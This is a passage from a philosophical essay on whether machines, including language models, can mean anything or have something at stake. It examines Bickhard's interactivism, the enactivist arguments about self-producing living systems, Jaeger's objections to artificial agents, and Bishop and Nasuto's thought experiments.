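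Cappelen and Dever respond to the objection that a model's intentionality is only derived, and their argument is much like Dennett's about the hibernation robot. Suppose Alex thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she learned the words from other people, who had already given them a meaning. If content with an outside source is merely derived, then the content of her thought is derived too, yet she still has beliefs. This argument removes one reason for denying that models have beliefs, but it gives no reason to think they have any.

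### Public meaning and something to lose

Suppose a model outputs "There is ice on the bridge" to a driver. If words get their meaning from their history, their function, the conventions of English or the model's designers, the sentence is about the ice and is true or false, whether or not the model has anything to lose. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the sentence has any meaning, but their reason is that the model lacks intentions, and they don't require a speaker to have anything at stake.

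Stakes might still matter to how the words got their meaning. On Millikan's account, people kept using warnings because warnings helped them, and a warning about ice helps only people whom ice can hurt. A defender of the stakes argument could accept that the model's sentence has meaning and say that it gets this meaning from people who had something to lose. Stakes would then be necessary for a language to exist, but not every speaker or machine that uses it would need to have something at stake.

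The conclusion of the stakes argument is only that nothing means anything *to* software. The public meaning of words can't refute this, because what a message means to its reader doesn't show what it means to its source. A nurse, for example, can understand an instruction that the doctor never had in mind. A driver has a reason to care about ice on the road, but a model that writes about it may have none. Some philosophers add that a model can't truly assert anything unless it is accountable for what it says.

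Cappelen and Dever challenge the argument directly by denying that software has nothing at stake. They hold that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, so its "life" would go less well if someone deleted it or trained it on misinformation. They think this could be bad for ChatGPT even if it felt no distress, just as it is bad for a person if their projects fail after their death. But they infer these stakes from ChatGPT's goals, and they infer the goals from the claim that it answers questions as an agent does. Someone who thinks that only a system with stakes can have goals of its own will reject that claim. Cappelen and Dever also asked Claude what it wants, and it listed understanding, being helpful and correcting its mistakes. We could expect a model trained on human writing and human ratings to produce such a list whether or not it wanted anything.

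## Anticipations that can fail for the system itself

Cappelen and Dever inferred what ChatGPT has at stake from its goals. Mark Bickhard instead starts with what a system needs in order to go on existing, and from that derives functions, anticipation and finally meaning. In his theory, interactivism, meaning begins in anticipation, as the anticipation argument requires. But Bickhard denies that present computers anticipate anything in the relevant sense, for a reason close to the stakes argument.

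### From a flame to a bacterium

Bickhard distinguishes two ways in which things last. A rock lasts because breaking it up takes more energy than usually reaches it, and it would still be there after a billion years sealed off from everything else. A candle flame is a process far from equilibrium, which means it lasts only while energy and matter keep flowing through it, so it goes out in a sealed jar.

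Some processes of this kind depend entirely on outside help. A reaction in a vat, for example, may rely on pumps to keep it supplied with chemicals. A candle flame helps keep itself burning. Its heat melts the wax, vaporises it after it rises up the wick, and keeps the vapour hot enough to burn. The heat also makes the air rise, which removes waste gases and draws in oxygen. But when the wax runs low, the flame has no other way to keep going.

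Unlike the flame, the bacterium can switch between ways of staying alive as its situation changes. In an example that Bickhard takes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, it keeps swimming as long as the sugar around it is growing more concentrated. If the sugar is getting weaker, it stops, tumbles and sets off again, until it happens to be heading towards more sugar. Swimming helps it survive in one direction and harms it in the other. Bickhard calls the flame "self-maintenant" and the bacterium "recursively self-maintenant", because the bacterium also maintains its ability to maintain itself.

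Whatever helps such a system persist serves a function for it. By this definition, a kidney serves a function if filtering blood helps keep the animal alive now, whatever kidneys did for its ancestors. Even when the kidney fails to serve that function, it still *has* it, because the animal's other processes depend on the kidney filtering blood.

Christensen and Bickhard argue in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function* that this explains why some failures are worse than others. Heart failure is lethal because every process in the body depends on circulation. But a short-sighted monkey may manage by listening harder and watching what its companions do. If we ask only whether selection favoured good hearts and good eyes, we can't tell which failure is worse.

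### How an action can turn out to be false

An activity helps a system only in suitable circumstances. So when the bacterium starts to swim, it presupposes that the circumstances suit swimming. Bickhard means only that swimming can't help the bacterium otherwise, not that the bacterium has a thought about its circumstances. If the presupposition is false, the interaction may go differently from what the system is prepared for. The system then ends up in an unexpected internal state, and Bickhard says that the anticipation was false for the system itself.

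The bacterium is a better example of the presupposition than of error detection. Suppose a chemist adds a substance that triggers its sugar sensors but doesn't feed it. The bacterium swims towards the substance as it would towards sugar, and it may starve without its sensors registering anything wrong. It can detect that it is heading down a gradient, but that is a change in its circumstances, not the failure of an expectation. To register a failed expectation, a system needs a state that specifies how things should turn out.

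Bickhard introduces such states with a frog that has two flies and a worm within reach. It can't catch all three at once, so it needs internal indications of what it could do to choose from. Each indication pairs an action, such as flicking its tongue to the left, with the internal state that should follow, such as the one that normally comes with eating. If the frog flicks its tongue and that state doesn't follow, the indication was false. In *Robots and Representations*, Bickhard adds a frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk. It can compare the indicated outcomes of eating and of jumping into the water, and choose the one with the higher priority. He insists that the outcomes are internal, because an indication of a fly out in the world would already be a representation, and representation is what he is trying to explain.

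The frog must also be ready to form these indications when no fly is there. Even when it sits in front of an empty leaf, it is already true that if a fly landed on the left, the frog would indicate a chance to eat there. These standing conditionals can branch, as they do for the flies and the worm, or form chains, as when a person has to open the refrigerator door before getting a drink.

Bickhard thinks large webs of such conditionals can represent objects. A child with a toy block can look at it, chew it, throw it, or turn it over to see the back. Each of these possibilities leads to the others, and they all remain if the child puts the block in a toy box, but not if someone burns it. Bickhard proposes that, for an infant, the block is nothing more than this stable group of possibilities. He also sketches an account of numbers. A system that tries an action three times before giving up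 contains an instance of three, and a second system that interacted with the first could detect it. These sketches make the theory more plausible, but they are far from explaining how a system could have a belief about Balzac's wedding.

### The frog's conditionals and a program's

The frog's readiness has the form of a conditional instruction that a programmer could write: if a fly appears on the left, set up an indication. The indication is a prediction, with the form that C. I. Lewis described, "given S, if A, then E". In the frog's case, given the fly, if the frog flicks its tongue, the state that goes with eating will follow.

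In the robots paper, Bickhard explains how to build this in software with two pointers, which are stored addresses of other places in the machine's memory. One leads to the subroutine that carries out the action, and the other to a location that will contain a 1 if the action ends as indicated. Neither pointer has to represent anything in the outside world, so the explanation isn't circular.

The heating device could use the same design. One pointer would lead to the instructions for running the heater for an hour, and the other to a location that would contain a 1 if the next reading is between 19 and 21 degrees. If the occupants installed the strong heater and forgot to update the model, the location would contain a 0 after an hour. The device would then have its own record that its prediction had failed, which it could use to correct the model.

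Bickhard accepts this consequence in the robots paper, where he writes that moderately complex robots have representations for themselves, and not only for their designers or users. He thinks ordinary programs lack a loop that runs from their outputs, through their surroundings, back to their inputs. Without it, a program can't act and then check whether the result was the one it indicated. He says the same of a neural network that only sorts its inputs into classes. The sorting may help a larger system select which indications to set up, but it doesn't represent anything on its own.

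Some newer systems have the loop. The Sokoban networks receive a board that their own moves have changed, and a language model that runs a command can then read the error message. To meet the rest of Bickhard's requirement, these systems would also have to indicate an outcome beforehand and register whether it occurred. Researchers can investigate whether they do by studying how they work, and nothing in the robots paper rules it out for software.

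### Why the system has to detect the error

Bickhard requires that a system be able to detect some of its own errors because he thinks it couldn't otherwise learn from them or use them to guide what it does. According to an old sceptical argument, nobody can meet this requirement, because to check a belief against the world, a person would have to step outside their own mind and compare the two. Bickhard replies that the system only has to compare the internal outcome it was prepared for with the one it reached, and that it has access to both.

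This gives a new way to decide whether the frog that swallows a lead pellet has made a mistake. If the frog was prepared only for the sensation of swallowing, the pellet produced the right outcome and the frog made no mistake. If it was prepared for the effects of digesting food, it made one, and might register it later. To find out which, a biologist would have to study this frog's nervous system rather than the history of its species. At most, the frog would learn that something had gone wrong, not that it had swallowed lead.

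Bickhard is right that an animal has no access to the history from which Millikan and Dretske derive content, but Dretske's pigeon can respond to an error without that access. If a reflection makes the pigeon peck and no grain arrives, the connection between its internal state and pecking can weaken. Detecting the missing grain is enough for the pigeon to learn, even if its history is what made the internal state a false sign of the lamp. Detecting errors may therefore be necessary for learning without being what gives a state its content.

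### Codes that borrow their content

Bickhard also objects to the idea that representations are basically codes. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S because people already know the letter, the dots and the connection between them. The code puts content into a form they can send along a wire, but it doesn't create that content.

Bickhard (1993), in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, argues that not every representation can be a code, meaning one that gets its content from another representation. If X gets its content from Y, and Y from Z, the series has to end somewhere. Suppose it ends with Z, and Z is also a code. Z has no other representation to borrow content from, so we can say only that Z represents whatever Z represents, which gives it no content. Bickhard concludes that the series must end in a different kind of representation, and he proposes anticipation.

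Harnad's learner with only a Chinese dictionary faces a similar regress, and Harnad would end it by connecting some symbols to the world. Bickhard doubts that a natural connection is enough. The number of neutrinos a detector in a mine picks up corresponds to what is happening inside the sun, but a physicist can learn about the sun from it only because they already know about neutrinos, fusion and how the two are related. Similarly, a scientist who can observe both a pattern of light and the activity in a frog's eye may notice that they match and treat the activity as a code for the light, but the frog has access only to the activity. There are also too many correspondences to choose from. When someone sees a table, the activity in their brain corresponds to the table, but also to the light in front of their eyes, the table as it was yesterday, and earlier causes all the way back to the Big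 Bang.

The argument works against anyone who thinks that definitions or correlations are enough for content. It shows, for example, that a programmer can't give a variable a meaning for the machine by labelling it "temperature". But Dretske and Millikan don't hold that view, and on their theories a state at the lowest level doesn't have to borrow its content from another representation. Bickhard's case against them has to rely on his requirement that the system have access to the content.

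### What the interviews add

Bickhard was more skeptical of machines in interviews. Faggella (2015), in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, reports him saying that Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, can't think, partly because it doesn't interact with the world, and more fundamentally because an interaction has to be able to succeed or fail, and "computers simply aren't normative". He traced this kind of normativity to systems far from equilibrium. A robot's battery runs down, but its parts are stable, as rocks are.

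Emerj's *A Robot Without a Body is Not Up for Thought*, also based on an interview, discusses robots that detect a low battery and plug themselves in. Almost every part of such a robot is still at equilibrium, and the article contrasts living things with a computer that has no stake in its own existence. Both interviews leave open that people may one day build machines that are far from equilibrium and have a stake in the world.

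This is hard to reconcile with the robots paper, which attributes representations to robots without mentioning equilibrium. The condition predates that paper. Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, cites his work from 1993 for the thermodynamic part of the theory, and the robots paper cites publications from as late as 1997. He may have taken the condition for granted when he wrote about pointers and subroutines. But the design he described works without it. The heating device, for example, registers the failed prediction in its memory location even though it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

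Bickhard would probably answer that the device registers a mismatch but not a failure. Physically, a 0 in a memory location is no worse than a 1. But some outcomes help a living thing stay alive and others don't, so which one occurs makes a difference to it.

This answer combines two standards, whether an anticipation is true and whether acting on it benefits the system, and an anticipation can meet one without meeting the other. Suppose a frog mistakes a shadow for a fly and lunges at it. It catches nothing, but the lunge happens to carry it out of a snake's reach. The frog's anticipation of eating was false, but acting on it helped the frog survive. Another frog correctly anticipates that it will catch and swallow a fly, but the fly is poisonous and kills it. An anticipation is true if the indicated outcome occurs and false if it doesn't, whether or not the system benefits. *Satisfaction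 conditions in anticipatory mechanisms* (Miłkowski, 2015) also explains what makes a representation correct by how anticipation works, as in rats finding their way.

Bickhard could reply that the 0 and the 1 don't indicate anything until they help keep some system going. On that view, being far from equilibrium is what makes a state an indication, which it must be before it can be true or false. But this reply works only if functions come solely from contributions to a system's present survival, which Dretske and Millikan deny. Someone who sides with them can say that the heating device's prediction was false, and use Bickhard's condition only to explain why its falsity didn't matter to the device.

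### Whether persistence can set a standard

It is not obvious why helping something persist should make anything correct or incorrect. Bickhard claims that functions are relative to persistence, not that persistence is good in itself. He also says that contributing to a system's persistence makes a real difference to what happens, because the system would otherwise end. A rock needs no such contribution, since it stays as it is without doing anything.

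David Hume argued that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. On the usual reconstruction, any new term in the conclusion must be defined in factual terms, so we can replace terms with their definitions until only factual terms remain. Bickhard answers that some definitions don't allow this. For example, David Hilbert's axioms for geometry define their terms through their relations to one another, and give no phrase that could replace each term. If Bickhard is right, this argument against deriving norms from facts fails, but he still has to show that norms come from the particular facts he relies on.

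Christensen and Bickhard answer the charge that their idea of a self-maintaining system hides a norm by defining such a system with two physical conditions. The system must hold together as a whole, and its processes must do work that helps it hold together. A rock holds together without doing any work, and many processes do work that doesn't hold anything together. The definition therefore isn't circular, but a critic can still ask why something that would end the process should count as a mistake. A house fire sustains itself much as a candle flame does, yet it would be odd to say that the fire had made a mistake when firefighters put it out. Christensen and Bickhard also count species and cities as self-maintaining, so events could be good or bad for a city regardless of how they affect its residents.

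Mossio, Saborido and Moreno defend a stricter version in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*. They think a flame has a norm, since it must behave in a certain way or cease to exist, but that its parts have no functions. The ingredients of a flame all contribute to a single pattern, whereas a cell makes different structures that contribute in different ways. For example, its membrane keeps chemicals concentrated inside it, and its DNA serves as a template for proteins.

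This gives a better account of which things have functions, but "must" still refers to what a system needs in order to continue, as in "a bridge must have supports or it will fall". Such a need may be enough to make sugar good for a bacterium in a modest sense, but it doesn't create an obligation. It also doesn't make any state true or false unless the state also specifies an outcome.

Accidental help poses a further difficulty. If everything that helps a system persist serves a function for it, then a stone that happens to roll into a predator's path serves a function for the prey. Bickhard mentions accidental contributions in a footnote and leaves them to a later book. Mossio and colleagues would call the stone useful but not functional, because the prey's body doesn't produce or maintain it. They say the same about oxygen, food and gravity.

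Their distinction doesn't exclude accidents involving the animal's own parts, since they hold that how rarely a contribution occurs makes no difference. They allow that supporting glasses may be a secondary function of the nose, and that the sound of a heart may have a secondary function if doctors use it for diagnosis. The lunge that saved the frog from the snake might therefore have a function too. That is tolerable in a theory of functions, but it is another reason not to judge whether an anticipation is true by whether the action helped.

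### How a computer's need for power differs from a cell's need for food

A running computer is also far from equilibrium. If it loses power, the computation stops, and ordinary working memory loses its contents because nothing refreshes them. But the processor, circuit board and files in permanent storage remain, so the computer can start again when the power returns. A cell needs food to maintain its machinery as well as to stay active, because its proteins decay quickly and it has to keep making new ones with the help of those it already has. If that process stops for long at normal temperatures, the cell falls apart, and supplying food afterwards doesn't restart it.

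Cells also work to obtain energy and repair themselves. Most computers, like the vat that depends on pumps, do neither. Even a process that helps to sustain itself may contribute very little to its own upkeep. Christensen and Bickhard give the example of the howl that occurs when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, where the amplifier provides almost all of what keeps the sound going.

A robot that plugs itself in when its battery runs low changes what it is doing to keep itself running, much as a bacterium tumbles when the sugar grows weaker. Bickhard objects that the robot's parts are like rocks. But he wrote in 2016 that self-maintenance concerns a system's relation to the conditions its processes need, and has nothing directly to do with producing components. The running robot has such a relation to its electricity supply. He added that a living thing's components are themselves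 slower processes that need maintaining. So the remaining difference is that a living thing, unlike the robot, has to maintain its body as well as its activity.

Even this difference has exceptions. Laboratories freeze bacteria, which stops their metabolism, and revive them years later. A frozen bacterium survives the interruption much as a computer does, because the cold keeps it from decaying. Conversely, a robot might store everything it had learned in memory that needs constant refreshing, and lose it all permanently if the battery ran out. Faggella reports Bickhard's suggestion that robots could begin to have a stake in the world by maintaining what they have learned and what they have become through learning. The metal and plastic in such a robot would be as close to equilibrium as in any other. If it would still have something at stake, then being made of materials near equilibrium,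 as rocks are, can't be what prevents present robots from having a stake.

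## The argument that only living things have something at stake

Bickhard suggested that a robot might come to have a stake in the world by maintaining what it had learned. The philosopher Hans Jonas and the enactivists he influenced ask for more. They think things matter to a system only if it has to keep producing itself, as living things do. The name "enactivist" also covers theories that only emphasise how organisms and their surroundings interact, as *Living systems* notes, but the argument belongs to those that start from self-production. It runs:

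1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings.
2. This exchange can fail, and then the organism ceases to exist.
3. So things can be good or bad for the organism.
4. So its surroundings mean something to it.
5. Machines do not exist in this way.
6. So nothing means anything to machines.

The conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise, that nothing can be good or bad for a system unless it exists as an organism does. If the first four steps are right, existing this way is enough for meaning, but something else might be enough too, just as sparrows are birds without being swans.

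### Metabolism and need

Jonas, a former student of Martin Heidegger, began with metabolism, the constant flow of matter and energy through an organism. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, describe his contrast between an organism and a stone. A stone remains the same stone because it consists of the same matter. An organism keeps replacing its matter, so only its form lasts, and it lasts only because the organism keeps rebuilding it.

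Jonas called an organism's relation to matter "needful freedom". An organism is free of any particular matter, since it can replace what it is made of, but it always needs more. A stone has neither the freedom nor the need. Heidegger had described human beings as concerned with their own existence, and Jonas extended this description to every organism. He held that an organism's purpose is to continue living, which it never achieves once and for all.

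He derived richer kinds of meaning from this basic need. As Di Paolo explains in a review, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, an animal that moves has to cope with the distance to its food and the time it takes to get there. It handles the distance through perception and movement, and the delay through emotion, by wanting something it doesn't have yet or fearing something that hasn't happened. Jonas doubted that this made animals better off, because their greater freedom also made their existence more precarious.

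In 1952, Jonas criticised cybernetics, a new science that aimed to explain how both machines and animals control themselves by feedback. He thought it had left out need. In *Naturalized Teleology*, Sachs describes Jonas's example of a torpedo with a human pilot, where the purpose of hitting the target belongs to the pilot. Jonas argued that if engineers replace the pilot with a device that corrects the torpedo's course, neither the device nor the torpedo acquires a purpose of its own. The torpedo is still an instrument of the people who launched it.

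The torpedo is a convenient example for Jonas because it destroys itself if it succeeds, whereas Dennett's hibernation robot has to find energy and avoid damage. But Jonas also argued that machines have no purposes of their own because their goals don't help make them what they are. An animal builds its body out of the food it finds, but a torpedo's steering doesn't build any part of the torpedo.

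Sachs thinks Jonas was right about cybernetics but wrong to conclude that science couldn't explain need. In a feedback loop, a system's output affects its later input. In an organism, the parts also produce and maintain one another, and biologists can study this directly. Mossio and his colleagues take this approach in their work on biological functions. If Sachs is right, a biologist can establish that a cell needs sugar without deciding whether the cell has an inner life.

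### Self-production and precariousness

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this kind of self-production autopoiesis. Kee (2018), in *Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism*, gives Varela's later definition, which has three conditions:

1. The system has a boundary that lets some things through.
2. Reactions inside the boundary produce the boundary.
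3. These reactions also regenerate the system's components.

A cell meets all three. Its membrane keeps the necessary chemicals together, and those chemicals make the membrane. A candle flame has no such boundary, and a computer does not make its own case.

Maturana went on to identify living with cognition. An organism's organisation determines which interactions are relevant to maintaining it, and for Maturana, acting within that range is cognition, even without a nervous system. But the original theory of autopoiesis excluded purposes. It described how a cell maintains itself, without implying that this was good for the cell.

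Andreas Weber and Varela added purposes in 2002, drawing on Jonas. Hverven and Netland distinguish two claims in this approach. The first is that an organism's parts produce one another and the whole, so the organism is the purpose of its own activity. The second is that this purpose exists for the organism itself, so things matter to it from its own point of view. From a bacterium's point of view, for example, sugar is food and not just a chemical. Enactivists use the term "sense-making" for the way an organism relates to its surroundings as good or bad for its continued existence. Evan Thompson made sense-making central to *Mind in Life* (2007), where he argued that human existence is an enriched version of something found in all life.

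Enactivists also say that organisms are precarious, in a technical sense. Suppose each process in a set depends on at least one other and supports at least one other. The set is precarious if each process would run down without the support of the rest. In a cell, the chemistry would stop if the membrane burst and the chemicals drifted apart, and the membrane would decay if the chemistry stopped. A wine glass is fragile but not precarious, because it doesn't have to do anything to stay whole. Two programs that restart each other after a crash aren't precarious either, because if someone deleted one, the other would keep running until something else made it crash.

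In *Life is Precious Because it is Precarious*, Froese supports the missing premise that nothing can matter to a system in any other way. On this view, life matters to an organism because it can die and must constantly create the conditions of its own existence. By adapting instead of passively falling apart, it expresses a value from which all more refined norms ultimately derive. Froese accepts that this won't satisfy anyone looking for a functionalist or logical solution, but thinks there is no such solution.

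The claim that nothing could matter without death is harder to accept than the claim that death matters. Suppose an animal could not die but could still go hungry. Its hunger would seem bad for it even though its existence was never in danger. Froese could reply that hunger exists only because real animals can starve, but this explains how hunger arose without explaining why it is bad for the animal.

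### Why Di Paolo added adaptivity

Suppose a cell has 10 units of energy, uses one unit a minute and dies if it runs out. In poor water it takes in half a unit a minute, so it will die in 20 minutes. In rich water it takes in one and a half units a minute, so its store grows. For now, the cell is producing itself in either case.

A cell either continues to produce itself or stops, so self-production alone can't explain why the poor water is already worse for the cell, or why the cell would leave before it was dying. Di Paolo (2005) added adaptivity to solve this problem in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. An adaptive system registers whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of its survival, and acts to reverse a dangerous trend. An adaptive cell would start to leave the poor water while it still had, say, eight units of energy. Self-production sets the limits, and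 adaptivity makes the cell respond to differences within them.

The heating device with a forward model can also detect that the room's temperature is moving out of its target range and correct the trend. But the occupants chose the range, and the device continues to exist whether or not the room gets cold. Adaptivity therefore gives a system something at stake only if it protects that system's existence.

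Even a living thing may not respond to what is good or bad for it. People can't sense high levels of radiation, for example, so they may stay in a place that is killing them. Researchers who build minimal models of life therefore distinguish establishing a norm from following one. An organism establishes norms just by needing certain conditions to survive. To follow them, it must be sensitive to whether those conditions are getting better or worse.

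A programmer can make a simulated cell seek food by giving it a rule to move to where there is more food. This behaviour helps keep the cell alive, but the processes that keep it alive don't affect where it goes, so it would follow the same rule if the food became poisonous. The bacterium that swims towards a useless substitute for sugar seems to have the same problem. Modellers have proposed that a cell would no longer be following its norms blindly if its metabolism affected how it moved.

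On this argument, an organism can follow a stand-in for what it needs instead of detecting its chances of survival directly, provided that the stand-in usually works and the organism's own self-maintaining processes determine how it responds. For example, people like sweet things, and sweetness was long a fairly good sign of energy, but they also like sweeteners that contain almost none. An organism that relies on a stand-in can be wrong about what is good for it, and it may never find out.

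### Storms, flames and metal beads

Like a living thing, a hurricane needs a constant supply of energy, which it draws from warm water, and it dissipates over land. If exchange with its surroundings were enough to give something a stake in what happens to it, reaching land would be bad for the hurricane, which few people would accept.

Hverven and Netland leave open whether tornadoes and candle flames have purposes in the basic sense of maintaining themselves. But they agree with Di Paolo and his colleagues that nothing so far shows that such things can adapt how they interact with their surroundings. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that organisms also differ from hurricanes in how they use energy. An organism uses it to build structures, such as enzymes and membranes, that direct its chemistry, and that chemistry then builds more such structures.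 A hurricane also uses energy but builds nothing comparable.

In a harder case, Benjamin De Bari, James Dixon and their colleagues put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and applied a high voltage. The beads formed a tree-like structure that repaired itself after damage. It moved towards sources of energy, changed shape to get around obstacles, and swept back and forth across the oil, collecting electric charge. Anyone who didn't know about the voltage might think the tree was looking for food.

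A simpler explanation is that such systems seem to tend towards states in which they use up the available energy faster, and with the voltage, oil and container the experimenters chose, those states happen to preserve the tree. If using up energy faster had required the tree to break apart, the same tendency would presumably have destroyed it. So the tree's behaviour helps it last, but this doesn't show that it behaves that way for that reason.

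The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has described a hypothetical chemical system, the autogen, that would come closer to doing that. A group of molecules would speed up one another's production and release a by-product that formed a shell around them. The shell would stop the molecules from drifting apart, and if it broke, they could make more of the by-product and rebuild it. Unlike the tree, the autogen would create the conditions for its own survival, but it would respond only to falling apart, not to smaller changes for the better or worse. A living cell seems to respond to smaller changes, as the tree does, and also to have norms of its own, which the tree may lack.

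In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) present a general theory of agency that distinguishes autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness. A system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on, and goal-directed if its activity tends to keep it viable. It is an agent if it also uses its own anticipation to adjust how it interacts with its surroundings. It is open-ended if it can change the conditions and norms that define its viability. The theory does not treat these as successive levels on a single scale. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all persist in or return to a stable state, but López-Díaz and Gershenson hold that their norms have different origins, so persistence isn't enough for agency.

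Their definition of a biological agent combines the stakes argument with the anticipation argument, because it requires an agent both to maintain itself and to anticipate. This excludes the flame but not every possible machine. They say explicitly that internally grounded purposes alone are not enough to distinguish every organism from every machine that people might build.

### Whether concern is a human projection

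Mario Villalobos and Dave Ward object to the claim that organisms are concerned about anything. They think Jonas projected purposes and concern from human experience onto the rest of life, in conflict with science. Jonas did rely on human experience. He imagined a god who knew the universe only through mathematics, and argued that this god could track all the matter passing through an organism but would miss the living individual. He wrote that "life can be known only by life", meaning that people recognise the living individual because they are alive themselves.

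The example may show that a purely mathematical description leaves out what it is like to be alive, but it doesn't show that a bacterium experiences anything. Jonas needs another reason to extend his description of being alive from people to all organisms.

Hverven and Netland find several replies in his work. One is that scientists chose to explain events without purposes as a matter of method, and did not discover that nature has none. Another is that nobody can consistently argue that purposes don't exist, because anyone who argues is trying to convince somebody. The first reply leaves room for purposes in nature but gives no evidence of them. The second is good evidence that people have purposes, but Villalobos and a colleague have argued that language makes people a special case, and that in other organisms directedness is "only in the eye of the observer".

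Jonas also appealed to evolution. People descend from simpler organisms by gradual steps, so it would be surprising if purposes appeared suddenly in humans. This is a good argument that apes and dogs have purposes, but a much weaker one for bacteria, because evolution can gradually produce something that was entirely absent at the start. Birds, for example, can fly even though they descend from single-celled organisms that had no ability to fly.

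Hverven and Netland put most weight on encounters. On their reading of Jonas, we recognise purposes in other living bodies by meeting them, rather than by finding purposes in ourselves first and then inferring them in others. This is a better description of how people get to know a dog. But people also seem to encounter purposes in things that aren't alive, as users of ELIZA did in the 1960s, so an encounter isn't enough to show that purposes are there. Hverven and Netland themselves think Jonas relied too much on how closely other organisms resemble humans.

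The argument depends heavily on whether concern involves feeling. Hverven and Netland say concern needn't be conscious. Kee quotes the philosopher Giovanna Colombetti, who similarly denies that all organisms have even minimal consciousness but holds that their organisation gives them a perspective from which the world acquires meaning. Kee thinks enactivists caused confusion by describing bacteria and people in the same terms, and would restrict sense-making to animals that can feel.

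If concern involves feeling, Villalobos and Ward have a strong case, because nobody has shown that bacteria feel anything. If it doesn't, a bacterium's "concern" may just be its maintaining itself and adapting to survive, which biologists can establish without projecting anything onto it. But meaning then depends on how a system is organised, and defenders of the argument must explain why only living matter could be organised that way.

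### Organisms that act against their survival

A honeybee dies defending its colony, and people sometimes give up their lives for others. If survival is the source of all value for an organism, this behaviour is hard to explain.

Jaeger replies that most self-sacrifice benefits the organism's offspring, relatives or other members of its species. Suicide is an exception, but Jaeger notes that overcoming the instinct to survive takes considerable effort. The benefit to relatives explains why the bee's behaviour evolved, but appealing to it replaces Jonas's standard, the bee's own continued existence, with one closer to Millikan's.

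A better reply is that an organism has to be alive to value anything, but can value things other than its own survival. Someone who runs into a burning house to save a child needs a metabolism to do it, but the metabolism isn't what they care about. This reply is plausible, but it weakens the premise that all value derives from staying alive. In a review of Jonas's book, Di Paolo asked whether sex and care for offspring get their value from metabolism or whether new forms of life introduce new values, and he found no answer in the book. He noted that if values can arise without metabolism, a machine that doesn't metabolise might have purposes of its own, but he left open whether this is possible.

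### Rat nerve cells and a mouse under control

Bishop and Nasuto's demand for a living body goes back to an earlier paper, *Of (zombie) mice and animats*, in which they imagine someone outside Searle's Chinese Room writing, in Chinese, "Are you hungry?" The man inside can use the rulebook to work out which characters go together, but his answer won't depend on whether he is hungry, so if nobody let him out, he could starve while still giving good answers in Chinese.

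This shows that the rules aren't connected to the man's needs. But according to the systems reply, the man isn't the one who understands Chinese, so his hunger may be irrelevant. A robot could also have a rule that connects the question to its battery level. Nasuto and Bishop answer that adding sensors would only make the rulebook longer. They think a genuine agent has internal drives that make it act, whereas a program only serves its designer's purposes.

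Nasuto and Bishop then consider the robot that Nasuto's team connected to living rat nerve cells. The cells came from foetal brains, and within about a month they had formed new connections and grown into a mature culture. The robot could avoid obstacles, but it learned no Chinese. Another laboratory trained a similar culture to steer in a chosen direction by varying the stimulation according to what the culture did. Nasuto and Bishop suggest that such training could in principle make a culture produce correct answers in Chinese.

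They infer that it still wouldn't understand them, because the robot isn't a body that regulates itself and keeps its nerve cells alive, and because the training would impose patterns that have nothing to do with what the cells need.

The zombie mouse is meant to remove the first of these defects. In a real experiment, Karl Deisseroth's laboratory made nerve cells in a mouse's brain sensitive to light. When the researchers shone light on the right side of its motor cortex, the mouse kept turning left, and when they turned off the light, it went back to exploring. Nasuto and Bishop imagine control fine enough to make a mouse press levers in an order that spells out correct answers to questions in Chinese. This mouse has a complete living body, but they argue that it wouldn't understand the answers, because its movements don't come from its own needs.

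The claim that the mouse wouldn't understand Chinese is probably right. But the mouse can still starve, so the example shows that having something at stake isn't enough to give meaning to everything a system does. It doesn't show that stakes are necessary. A simpler reason the mouse wouldn't understand is that the equipment controlling it chooses the answers, and the mouse does little more than move its paws.

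In their 2026 paper, Bishop and Nasuto describe the zombie mouse differently, as a creature that seeks food and avoids predators exactly like a normal mouse but has no inner life. This version makes their argument harder to defend. If the creature digests its food and rebuilds its body, it has something at stake by their own standard. If it doesn't, it is a robot, and they are trying to settle whether a robot could have an inner life.

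The rat cells raise a similar difficulty. Nasuto agreed, when Mazur interviewed him in *Darling, Which Of Us Is The Robot?*, that the robot "dies" when its culture does, usually after three months, but only in quotation marks, because the culture isn't sentient. Yet Maturana's account of life doesn't require sentience. Each cell in the dish has a metabolism and can die, so on that account its surroundings mean something to it, even if nothing means anything to the robot.

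### Jaeger's case against artificial agents

Jaeger defends the premise about machines by comparing organisms with algorithms, which are precisely defined sequences of operations. The first difference is that organisms produce themselves. A cell's most basic goal is to go on living, and nobody gave it that goal. A program's goals, even ones as general as finding patterns in text, come from the people who write, train or use it.

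Engineers also design computers so that the same software can run on many different machines, which separates the program from its physical basis. A cell has no such separation, because its DNA specifies the enzymes that read the DNA, and those enzymes work only if they fold correctly, which depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains. Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but the chip running the program stays the same when a simulated cell builds a simulated membrane.

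Cells do differ from current computers in this way, but it is disputed whether meaning requires what cells have. Jaeger's point about goals doesn't establish that it does, because a system whose goals first came from outside can still develop purposes of its own, as Dennett's hibernation robot illustrates.

Finally, Jaeger argues that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and ambiguous and problems are poorly defined, whereas an algorithm has only well-defined data. Jaeger wrote in 2023 that, for this reason, nothing in a purely formal system can have a double meaning. Language models can now explain puns and ask what a vague request means. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but nobody can now show that programs aren't agents by saying that they can't handle ambiguity.

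Jaeger also applies different standards to organisms and programs. On Jaeger's account, even a bacterium uses predictive models to pursue its goals, though these "models" may be simple mechanisms that don't represent anything. By that standard, many programs use predictive models too, and those in the Sokoban networks are more elaborate than any a bacterium is known to have. But the networks have no life that their predictions help to preserve, as the bacterium does, so Jaeger's case depends on having something at stake rather than on anticipation.

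### Why being good or bad is not yet being true or false

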